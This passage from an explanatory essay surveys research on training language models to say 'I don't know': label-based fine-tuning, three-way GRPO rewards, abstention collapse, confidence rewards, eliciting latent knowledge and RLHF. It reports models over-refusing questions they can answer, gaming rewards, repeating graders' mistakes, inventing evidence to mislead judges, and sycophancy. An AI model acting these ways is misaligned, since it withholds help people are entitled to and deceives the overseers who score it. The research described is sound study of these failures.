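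Requiring a majority amounts to a confidence threshold of about 50 per cent, which suits a test that deducts one point for each wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost three points, the threshold would be 75 per cent, and the developer would keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten samples were right. The question about sotorasib would then also get "I don't know".

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, used a simpler test. They asked the model each question once and sorted the questions by whether its answer matched the key. In their main version, they kept the correct answer in every training example, followed it with the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and ended with "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. A user of such a model gets a guess with a warning instead of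 a refusal, and so loses fewer right answers.

The drawback is that the model still learns to produce answers it doesn't know, which Schulman warned against, though it also learns to flag them. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one pass, and the results for PaLM 2-S suggest that this is too short for unknown facts to do much damage. A single attempt is also a rough test of what the model knows. If a model gets the sotorasib question right six times in ten, the procedure would label that question "unsure" four times in ten.

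### Refusing too much

Goldberg called it an open question how to keep a model from learning to say "I don't know" too often. A study by Gekhman and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the problem. They replaced the Unknown answers in the half-known, half-Unknown training set with "I don't know" and trained the model again. It got 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered right, compared with 43.0 per cent for the model trained on the true answers, but it answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions. The table gives their results per 100 questions.

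| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" labels, early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" labels, 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones per 100 questions. That trade-off is good for most purposes, because the model with the new labels scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points. The labels also protected the model against long training, since its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent after 50 passes.

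The loss of right answers is still surprising, because Gekhman and colleagues labelled a question "I don't know" only if the base model had answered it wrongly in all 170 attempts, so the model was never trained to decline a question it could sometimes answer. It seems to have also started refusing questions about facts it knew only weakly. The mix of examples may have contributed, since half of the training answers were "I don't know", while only about 36 per cent of the questions in the full collection were Unknown.

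Using fewer samples adds to the problem because more of the labels will be wrong. If the base model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that no more than five of ten samples will be right, in which case the majority rule labels the question "I don't know". The invented test of 100 questions used earlier had 30 questions of this kind. If they were training questions, about 11 would get the wrong label for a 50 per cent threshold, though the base model would, on average, answer between 6 and 7 of those 11 correctly. Taking 50 samples for each question would reduce the chance of a wrong label to about 10 per cent, but would require five times as much sampling.

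A model will also pass the ten-sample test by chance, without knowing the answer, if the answer is easy to guess. Composite numbers caused a similar problem for Kadavath and colleagues.

### New kinds of question

These labels are useful only if the model learns to recognise when it lacks an answer, and not just which topics tend to be followed by "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues checked this by training models on half of the subject areas in a question set and testing them on the other half. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The table gives the scores, in per cent, on the subject areas left out of training. ParaRel is a set of factual questions, and "plain" means fine-tuning on the correct answers alone.

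| Base model | ParaRel, R-Tuning | ParaRel, plain | MMLU, R-Tuning | MMLU, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

Plain fine-tuning did better than R-Tuning in two of the six comparisons, and R-Tuning's advantage was large only for the biggest of the three models. On subject areas that were in the training set, R-Tuning did better in all six comparisons, though always by less than half a point on ParaRel. When Zhang and colleagues trained on five question sets combined, R-Tuning also did better on a sixth set that was not used in training.

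They conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task and improves with more varied training. The results for the largest model and for the mixed training suggest this. But the new subject areas came from the same question sets as the old ones and had the same format, so this is an easy test of transfer. Average precision also depends only on the ranking of answers, so a model could score well and still decline far too many questions on a new subject, as happened with the P(IK) estimates of Kadavath and colleagues.

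Better labels can't give a model an internal signal it lacks, which is why Cheang and colleagues had little success in training Llama to refuse instead of making errors like saying Obama was born in Chicago. Training a model to express uncertainty about obscure places also gives it no practice in recognizing when a question leaves out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight.

### Labels that go out of date

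The labels describe the model that answered the sampled questions, but training then changes that model, so the labels can become outdated. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned model answered between 52.9 and 69.9 per cent of the MaybeKnown questions correctly at the early stop, depending on which examples it was trained on. After 50 passes over Unknown facts, it failed many questions that the base model had always answered correctly. Labels based on the base model's answers would still have marked the facts tested by those questions as known.

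A new base model makes the labels wrong in a more obvious way. Suppose the developer pretrains again on newer text that discusses *Solo* at length, but reuses the old fine-tuning examples. The label "I don't know" for the Han Solo question now teaches the model to withhold a fact it has. This problem is the other half of Schulman's argument, and here the developer's precaution causes it. Giving the model a search engine would have a similar effect, because many questions it couldn't answer from memory would become easy.

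The remedy is to sample answers to the questions again for each new model, and perhaps several times during training. More careful sampling takes more computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to sort their whole collection of questions for one model, and gave this as a reason for not repeating the study on other models.

### The need for an answer key

All of these methods need training questions with known answers, which are easy to get for short questions about facts from Wikidata. For a biography or a plot summary, the developer would have to check each statement and then write a version that keeps only the facts the model has learned. Kang and colleagues say this can be expensive. Labellers also often can't tell which statements are true.

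Zhang and colleagues tried sorting the questions without a key. In this variant, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers disagreed, using entropy:

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of the ten samples that gave a particular answer. If all ten agree, *u* is 0. If six are "KRAS G12C" and four are "KRAS G12D", it is about 0.67, and if all ten are different, it is about 2.3. They labelled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure" and the other half "sure". Average precision was generally higher than when they sorted the questions by correctness. They also found that training a model on these labels worked better than measuring disagreement directly on the test questions and discarding the most uncertain ones.

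This removes the answer key from only part of the procedure, because the training examples still contained the correct answers. The fixed split is also arbitrary, since it labels half of the questions "unsure" even if the model can answer nearly all of them, or nearly none. And if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers have an entropy of zero, so the procedure pairs that question with "I am sure". A larger model may not help, since Tan and colleagues found that such consistent errors were no rarer in larger models.

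## What reinforcement teaches about truthfulness

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so the developer doesn't need to find out in advance which facts the model has stored, as they would with imitation. A model that lacks a fact will usually get the question wrong and score poorly. Reinforcement learning also scores new answers as the model changes, whereas labels for supervised fine-tuning go out of date.

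Schulman wanted to use imitation to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement to teach it when to do so. According to The Decoder, he thought this could work because models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. He proposed a scale with different rewards for answering confidently, hedging and declining to answer.

For example, suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. A hedged answer ("I think it's KRAS G12C, but I'm not sure") earns half a point if it is right and loses half a point if it is wrong, and "I don't know" scores 0. The table gives the expected reward for each response.

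| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30% | −1.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

The best policy is to answer plainly when the model's chance of being right is above 75 per cent, hedge when it is between 50 and 75 per cent, and decline when it is below 50 per cent. The model doesn't need to be told this chance for each question. If some internal signal correlates with right answers, training can connect that signal to the choice between the three responses.

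### One question, eight answers

Most recent experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The software samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving two right answers, five wrong answers and one "I don't know". The table compares two ways of scoring these answers.

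| | Reward, right or not | Advantage | Reward, three-way | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2 answers) | 1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.60 |
| "I don't know" (1 answer) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Wrong (5 answers) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |

Suppose a group of eight responses has two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else 0, the group mean is 0.25, so training discourages the abstention as much as a wrong answer. If a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the mean is −0.375, so training encourages the abstention. With five right and two wrong, the mean would be +0.375 and this three-way reward would discourage the abstention. It therefore favours abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong and answering those it usually gets right. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that the three-way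 reward fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50 per cent, as a penalty of one point per error does.

Neither reward affects abstention if none of the eight samples is an abstention. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* when they trained a 2-billion-weight model from IBM's Granite family on mathematics problems. Before training, the model almost never said "I don't know", although the prompt offered that option. Reinforcement raised its accuracy from about 50 to 66 per cent, but it still never declined. When they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement on examples that included "I don't know", it later declined 39 per cent of the problems. This supports Schulman's division of labour, although the added examples also reduced accuracy to 35 per cent.

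### What rewarding accuracy does

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 model, with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Jha and colleagues say that such methods reduce hallucinations but do not eliminate them. InstructGPT's rewards came from people's judgements, so they could at least penalise obvious inventions. But a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right gives a lucky guess full credit.

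In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that scored answers only as right or wrong. After training, the model never declined to answer. Without search, its accuracy on CRAG, a set of factual questions, rose from 40.1 to 42.8 per cent, but its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5 to 57.2 per cent.

This kind of reward can also damage calibration. Suppose that on many questions, a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and each answer is right that often. Sampling in these proportions gets 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, of the questions right. Always giving the more likely answer gets 60 per cent right, so the reward pushes the model to do that. The model then gives that answer with a probability near 100 per cent, although it is still right only 60 per cent of the time.

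This may help explain why, in OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they sampled several responses from Llama to each question and took the most common one. With the original model, taking more samples led to fewer wrong answers, more right ones and more abstentions. After training for accuracy alone, by imitation or reinforcement, this method helped much less, and the model almost never abstained.

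### Giving abstention its own reward

Wei and colleagues then trained the same model with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The table shows average results per 100 questions on four question sets, which the model answered without search. The label-based version follows R-Tuning and uses "I don't know" as the training answer for every question where all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers attempted |
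|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38% |
| Imitating correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 25% |
| Imitating answers and "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60% |

The model trained on labels and the one trained on three-way rewards declined about equally often. But the label-trained model was no more accurate on the questions it attempted than the original model had been, so on average its choice to decline had little to do with whether it would have been right. The three-way reward removed about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions and only one right answer. This is good evidence that reinforcement can teach a model to decline the questions it would get wrong, even when imitation does not.

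The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent, comes from one case, Llama on CRAG with search results in the prompt. Accuracy in that case also rose, from 48.8 to 56.6 per cent. On average, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave about four fewer right answers per 100 questions without search, and one fewer with it.

A rerun by another group was less favourable. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained both models on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and compared the three-way reward with their own method. These are their results per 100 questions on the same set.

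| | Llama, right | Llama, wrong | Qwen, right | Qwen, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 44.5 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 24.2 |

With the three-way reward, Qwen declined 83 per cent of the questions and lost almost half of its right answers. KARL avoids this by changing the reward for abstention from question to question. If at least one answer in the group is right, "I don't know" loses a point, just as a wrong answer does. If none is right, it earns a point. At first, KARL applies this rule to only half of the data and uses a right-or-wrong reward for the rest, so that the model practises recalling facts before it learns to decline. When the researchers used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

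KARL keeps more right answers partly because it favours answering at a lower level of accuracy. In the group of eight, two right answers would be enough for KARL to penalise the abstention, although the model is right only a quarter of the time. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious errors are. Gao and colleagues tested KARL and the three-way reward on four question sets with each model. If each wrong answer loses one point, KARL scores higher in seven of the eight comparisons. If it loses three, KARL scores higher in only two, though neither method was designed for that penalty.

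Pan and colleagues also adjust the reward to each question. They add 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of an abstention, where *p* is the share of attempted answers that are right, and leave the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged. In the group of eight, *p* is 2/7, so the abstention's advantage would rise from 0.44 to 0.87. They report better abstention than with the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 test sets. That is close to what chance would produce if the two methods were equally good, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once.

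Another approach, which Pan and colleagues attribute to Wu and colleagues (2026), lets the user state the required confidence *t* and sets the reward for abstaining to 2*t* − 1. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so the model should answer when *p* is greater than *t*. This applies the idea of an open rubric to training, and the same model could then be used for a quiz, with a low *t*, and in a pharmacy, with a high one.

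### Questions that leave something out

A model trained only on solvable problems is never rewarded for recognising that a problem has no solution. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied the consequences in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. According to the summary by Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) in *Abstain-R1*, that study found that models invent missing conditions to complete an answer. *AbstentionBench* also concluded that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fail on unanswerable questions.

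Liang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct final answers, with the related DeepSeek-V3. R1 declined fewer unanswerable questions than V3 on all three test sets (52 per cent against 58, 9 against 31, and 64 against 72), but it was somewhat more accurate on answerable questions. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

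A test on a smaller model is more informative. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement on a mixture in which about 30 per cent of the problems were unanswerable. One of their examples states that cos(arctan *x*) = *x* for a positive number *x*, and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or a full point if the model also correctly identified what was missing. On an answerable one, a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. (Answers in the required format earned another point in both cases.)

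The table gives the results on their main test set, in per cent. The last column is the share of answerable questions for which the model's answer was "I don't know".

| | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: found what was missing | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
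| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| Full training | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |
| Training without unanswerable problems | 4.4 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.5 |

The jump from 9.4 to 68.1 per cent overstates what reinforcement added. Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model to 59.2 per cent. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, reinforcement increased refusals of unanswerable questions by 16 points and correct explanations by 18.

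The last row shows how much the results depend on the training mixture. When trained without unanswerable problems, the model answered nearly everything, and its accuracy on the answerable questions was about 10 points higher than the fully trained version's. Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves accuracy, which is true compared with the original model, but the model would have answered more questions correctly if it hadn't also learned to decline.

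Their reward also depends on whether information is missing from the prompt or from the model's knowledge. If a problem is complete but too hard for the model, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so the model should guess. This training could teach a model to ask for the dog's weight, but it would teach the model to make up a date if applied to questions about strangers' birthdays, since those all have an answer.

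### When a model stops answering

A model can avoid all mistakes by never answering, and some rewards push models towards this. Jha and colleagues varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If *r* is the reward for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained the Granite model with 2 billion weights and a Qwen model with 4 billion.

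| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Each question had four options, so at −0.5 a blind guess scores as well on average as abstaining. The models probably differed because Qwen was more accurate before training, getting 67.5 per cent of the questions right compared with Granite's 46.8 per cent. Granite's refusals jumped when the break-even confidence passed its average accuracy, whereas Qwen's average accuracy stayed above the break-even confidence throughout.

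Granite could, to some extent, tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that couldn't would do best to decline every question when declining earns a reward of 0.3. When declining earned 0, Granite still answered about a fifth of the questions and got roughly 70 per cent of those right, which is above the 65 per cent needed to break even at a reward of 0.3. At 0.3, it therefore seems to have given up answers that were worth giving. This is tentative, because the test had only about 100 questions.

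Once a model says "I don't know" to every question, GRPO gives no training signal for it to start answering again. All eight samples for a question receive the same reward, so each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. This also happens when all eight samples are wrong or all eight are right, but a model that always abstains gets zero advantages on every question.

Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, they found many groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever they are rewarded more than errors. With the three-way reward and 64 questions per training batch, the model soon declined every question and stopped learning. Larger batches kept the model from declining every question, but accuracy still fell sharply at first.

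During reinforcement learning, a model can stop answering even questions it gets right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, trace this to an internal readout that many questions share and that influences whether the model answers. If the training mixture is hard enough that answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions shifts the shared readout towards declining, so the model declines the easy ones too.

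Suppose the model answers with probability *p* and otherwise declines. The reward's push on this choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty to pull the model back when it drifts from the original. Che and colleagues prove that the pull of the standard penalty on this choice contains the same factor, so the push and the pull weaken together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on the developer's chart.

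Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B by training it on a mixture of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard questions, which it usually got wrong. They tracked how it responded to 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer one of these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, which indicates that training on the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

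The same thing happened in a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, which refused almost every question for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered. Both experiments were designed to meet the theory's conditions, and both required the model to begin with one of two words, one marking an answer and the other a refusal. They therefore don't show how often collapse would occur in a chatbot that can decline in its own words.

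GRPO can also undo a developer's choice of penalty. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82 per cent confident, and the model abstains in seven of eight samples. The remaining answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. When answers are this rare, the penalty is in effect equal to the reward for a right answer, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Training will therefore encourage a model that is 60 per cent confident to answer.

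Che and colleagues don't think their theory conflicts with the good results from three-way rewards. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, which this effect does not change, and search results in the prompt may have made answering worthwhile on average. Pan and colleagues used the same rewards for 20 steps in batches of 64 questions. They reported no collapse, although Gao and colleagues saw a model stop answering entirely at that batch size. The training questions seem to matter as much as the reward formula.

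### Rewarding a report of confidence

A model can't escape into silence if it has to answer every question and also state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues (2025) introduced a reward of this kind, known as RLCR, which combines correctness with a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. With equal weights, it is

reward = *y* − (*y* − *c*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it says 60 per cent, it gets 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it says 90 per cent, it gets 0.99 or −0.81, which averages only 0.27. Saying 30 per cent also averages 0.27. The best report is the true probability, and the same holds for any other chance of being right.

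MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by 90 per cent in the best case while maintaining or improving accuracy, both on the training tasks and on new ones. But good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get the maximum score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of being right and reports this honestly, its average score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.79. Deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence would raise it to 1. Che and colleagues prove that giving correctness more weight than the Brier score always rewards the model for being right more often. With equal weights, the incentive to improve disappears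 when accuracy and confidence are both zero, so training could get stuck at that point.

Their fix for collapse gives correctness twice the weight of the Brier score and removes "I don't know" from training. The model no longer learns to choose between answering and declining, so the learning signal for that choice can't fade. Instead, after training, the software withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below a chosen threshold. The developer can set a high threshold for medical questions and a low one for trivia without retraining the model, which partly answers the objection that no single penalty suits every use.

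They tested this on the mixture of questions that had led the 1.5-billion-weight model to stop answering. The share of questions it answered rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and its average squared error in confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-weight model ended up answering 98 per cent of the questions, with 94 per cent accuracy and an error of 0.05.

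These results show that the model kept answering, but they are weaker evidence of how well it recognised its mistakes. If the accuracy and error figures cover the same questions, the smaller model could have got an error of 0.21 by reporting 69 per cent confidence every time. The researchers also used a trained probe to read the model's confidence from its activations, so they didn't test whether it could state its confidence in words.

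### How partial the success is

Even after successful training, many of the answers a user receives are wrong. On average, the three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers without search from 53.1 to 20.5 per 100 questions, but that was still 40 per cent of the answers it attempted. With search results, the share was 30 per cent. After KARL training, Llama's share on Natural Questions was 28 per cent. Training taught these models to withhold many of their wrong answers, though not always most of them, and it often reduced the number of right answers too.

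These models are small, and their error rates may not carry over to larger commercial systems. Farquhar and colleagues' phrase "only partially successful" still fits the published experiments, but training can now remove more than half of a model's wrong answers while keeping nearly all of its right ones.

That judgement applies to short answers, because all of these experiments used questions or problems with one result to check. Long answers are harder to score. The Decoder reports Schulman's observation that they are rarely entirely wrong and usually mix true and false statements, or contain a single mistake in 100 lines of code. The reward model OpenAI used at the time could rank two answers but gave no good measure of how much better one was. It might rank a biography with one invented date above one with two or one with ten, but give little indication that the second gap was larger.

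A three-way reward doesn't solve this. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 36 per cent, so a strict grader would mark most of these biographies as wrong. GRPO would then apply the same negative advantage to every word, including those in the true claims. Declining to write the biography would avoid the penalty, but leaving out the doubtful claim would serve the reader better. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that three-outcome rewards are less suited to long answers.

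Reinforcement therefore probably works less well on long answers, but these experiments don't measure the difference. Chakrabarti found that errors become more frequent over the course of an answer, so the later claims most need a precise signal. Scoring each claim separately would provide one, but someone would have to check all 20 claims in every sampled biography. With eight samples per question, that is 160 checks for a single training step on one person's biography.

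## Training for truth when the supervisor does not know the answer

Scoring a biography claim by claim helps only if the checker can tell which claims are true. Supervised fine-tuning has the same requirement, because someone has to write or approve the example answers. Both methods reward what the supervisor marks as true, whether the supervisor is a person, a reward model, an answer key or a program. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a method that also works on questions "to which humans might not know the answer". On such questions, training can reward a false answer as readily as a true one.

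The argument for this limit has four premises, and each holds better in some settings than in others.

1. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This applies to reinforcement and also to imitation, where the score is similarity to the example answer. Developers can weaken the effect by stopping early or by penalising drift from the original model.
2. The score depends on what the supervisor accepts. This is true of ratings, reward models and answer keys. A program that checks formal proofs is the nearest thing to an exception, because an invalid proof should never pass. Tests of computer code are looser, since a faulty program can pass all of them.
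3. The supervisor sometimes accepts a false answer and rejects the true one. This is rare in school arithmetic and common where the supervisor lacks time or expertise.
4. The model can predict when this will happen. It often can for popular misconceptions, which its training text repeats. It can't for typing errors, because no rule determines which question the supervisor will mistype.

When all four conditions hold, a model gets its highest score by repeating the supervisor's mistakes. Where the supervisor is right, true answers are also the approved ones, so the score is the same whether the model has learned to give true answers or approved ones.

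### A grader with 50 mistakes

Suppose a grader marks answers to 1,000 factual questions, is mistaken about 50 of them, and gives a point to any answer that matches her own belief. A model has stored all the true answers and can also predict what the grader believes. It scores 950 if it always gives the true answer and 1,000 if it always gives the grader's answer, so training favours the grader's answers, including the 50 that are wrong.

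The training can still help. A model that starts with 600 right answers can gain 350 points just by giving more true answers. The approved answer differs from the true one only for the last 50 points.

More careful marking narrows the gap. If the grader drops 80 questions she is unsure about, including 40 of her 50 mistakes, the truthful model scores 910 out of 920 and the imitator scores 920. If she removes all 50 mistakes, the two models score the same, and training on these marks favors neither.

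If an expert corrects 30 of the 50 wrong marks, the truthful model scores 980, while a model that repeats the grader's original beliefs scores 970. But a model that predicts the corrected marks, including the 20 mistakes the expert missed, still scores 1,000.

The imitator also has to predict the grader's mistakes fairly well. Suppose it gives false answers to 60 questions, and the grader holds the predicted false belief on 35 of them but knows the right answer to the other 25. The imitator gains 35 points and loses 25, for a total of 960. If those numbers were reversed, it would score 940, less than the truthful model. A false answer raises its expected score only where the grader is more likely to hold the predicted false belief than the true one.

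### Translating or simulating

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the same distinction with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system has to take this tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so it must contain information about the tampering. To extract this information, the developers add a second output, called the reporter, and train it on people's answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

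Training could produce a reporter that is a direct translator, which converts the system's internal information into terms people use, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people labelling the footage ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better in training because it copies the mistake. If the developers use only scenes that people can judge with confidence, both reporters give the same answers, so the data do not determine which one training will produce.

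Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) applies this to language models. It argues that if a long list of marked answers contains one mistake, the only rule that fits every mark is to say what the questioner believes. This is too strong as a prediction of what a model will learn, because training doesn't require a perfect fit, and a model could memorise the one mistaken answer while telling the truth elsewhere. Fifty mistakes that follow a pattern would be a more serious problem.

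Even if training favors simpler solutions, it may not find the translator. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researchers argue that translation could be more complicated than simulating a person, even though the system has already located the diamond. This could happen if, for example, the system represents the diamond atom by atom.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which rewards a reporter for varying its answers more, for instance when the system's internal state changes. A reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary arbitrarily, much as confabulations do.

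These arguments establish that a training method could fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues look for a method with no conceivable counterexample, though they think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly.

The story also assumes that the system has the relevant fact. When DeepSeek-V3 gives a date for Kalai's birthday, it may have no stored date to report. In that case, it has at most an internal sign that it is guessing. The grader can't see that sign, so a grader who doesn't know the birthday can't tell whether the model recalled the date or made it up.

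### People who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested what happens when training rewards approval. They trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. They also trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

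Then 35 readers and ten student programmers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
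|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In the first row, readers did worse than chance. Both versions of the passage model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case, the trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the reader gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

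Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for being correct. These gave more correct answers, and their false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement itself, were the main cause. But the control covered only 160 of the 250 questions in each task. The correct answers to the passage questions came from people with unlimited time, so the study tested supervisors who were short of time. The problem could be worse where nobody knows the answer.

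Misled graders would also undermine rewards for abstention. Suppose the three-way reward of +1, 0 and −1 depends on a grader who accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then breaks even when

*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = 1/2

The confidence threshold is the usual 50 per cent with a perfect grader, for whom *f* is 0. It falls to 29 per cent at the programmers' initial false-positive rate of 29.6 per cent, and to 4 per cent at their later rate of 47.9 per cent. If *f* is above one half, as it was for the readers after training, even an answer with no chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". These results are calculations of what such graders would reward. Wen and colleagues did not observe them, because the models in their study couldn't abstain.

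### Reward models that favour agreement and confidence

A reward model can learn people's weaknesses from their ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies to a user who stated one. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction in 95 per cent of cases.

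That figure exaggerates the preference for agreement, because a bare correction is also less informative. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 samples using a similar reward model.

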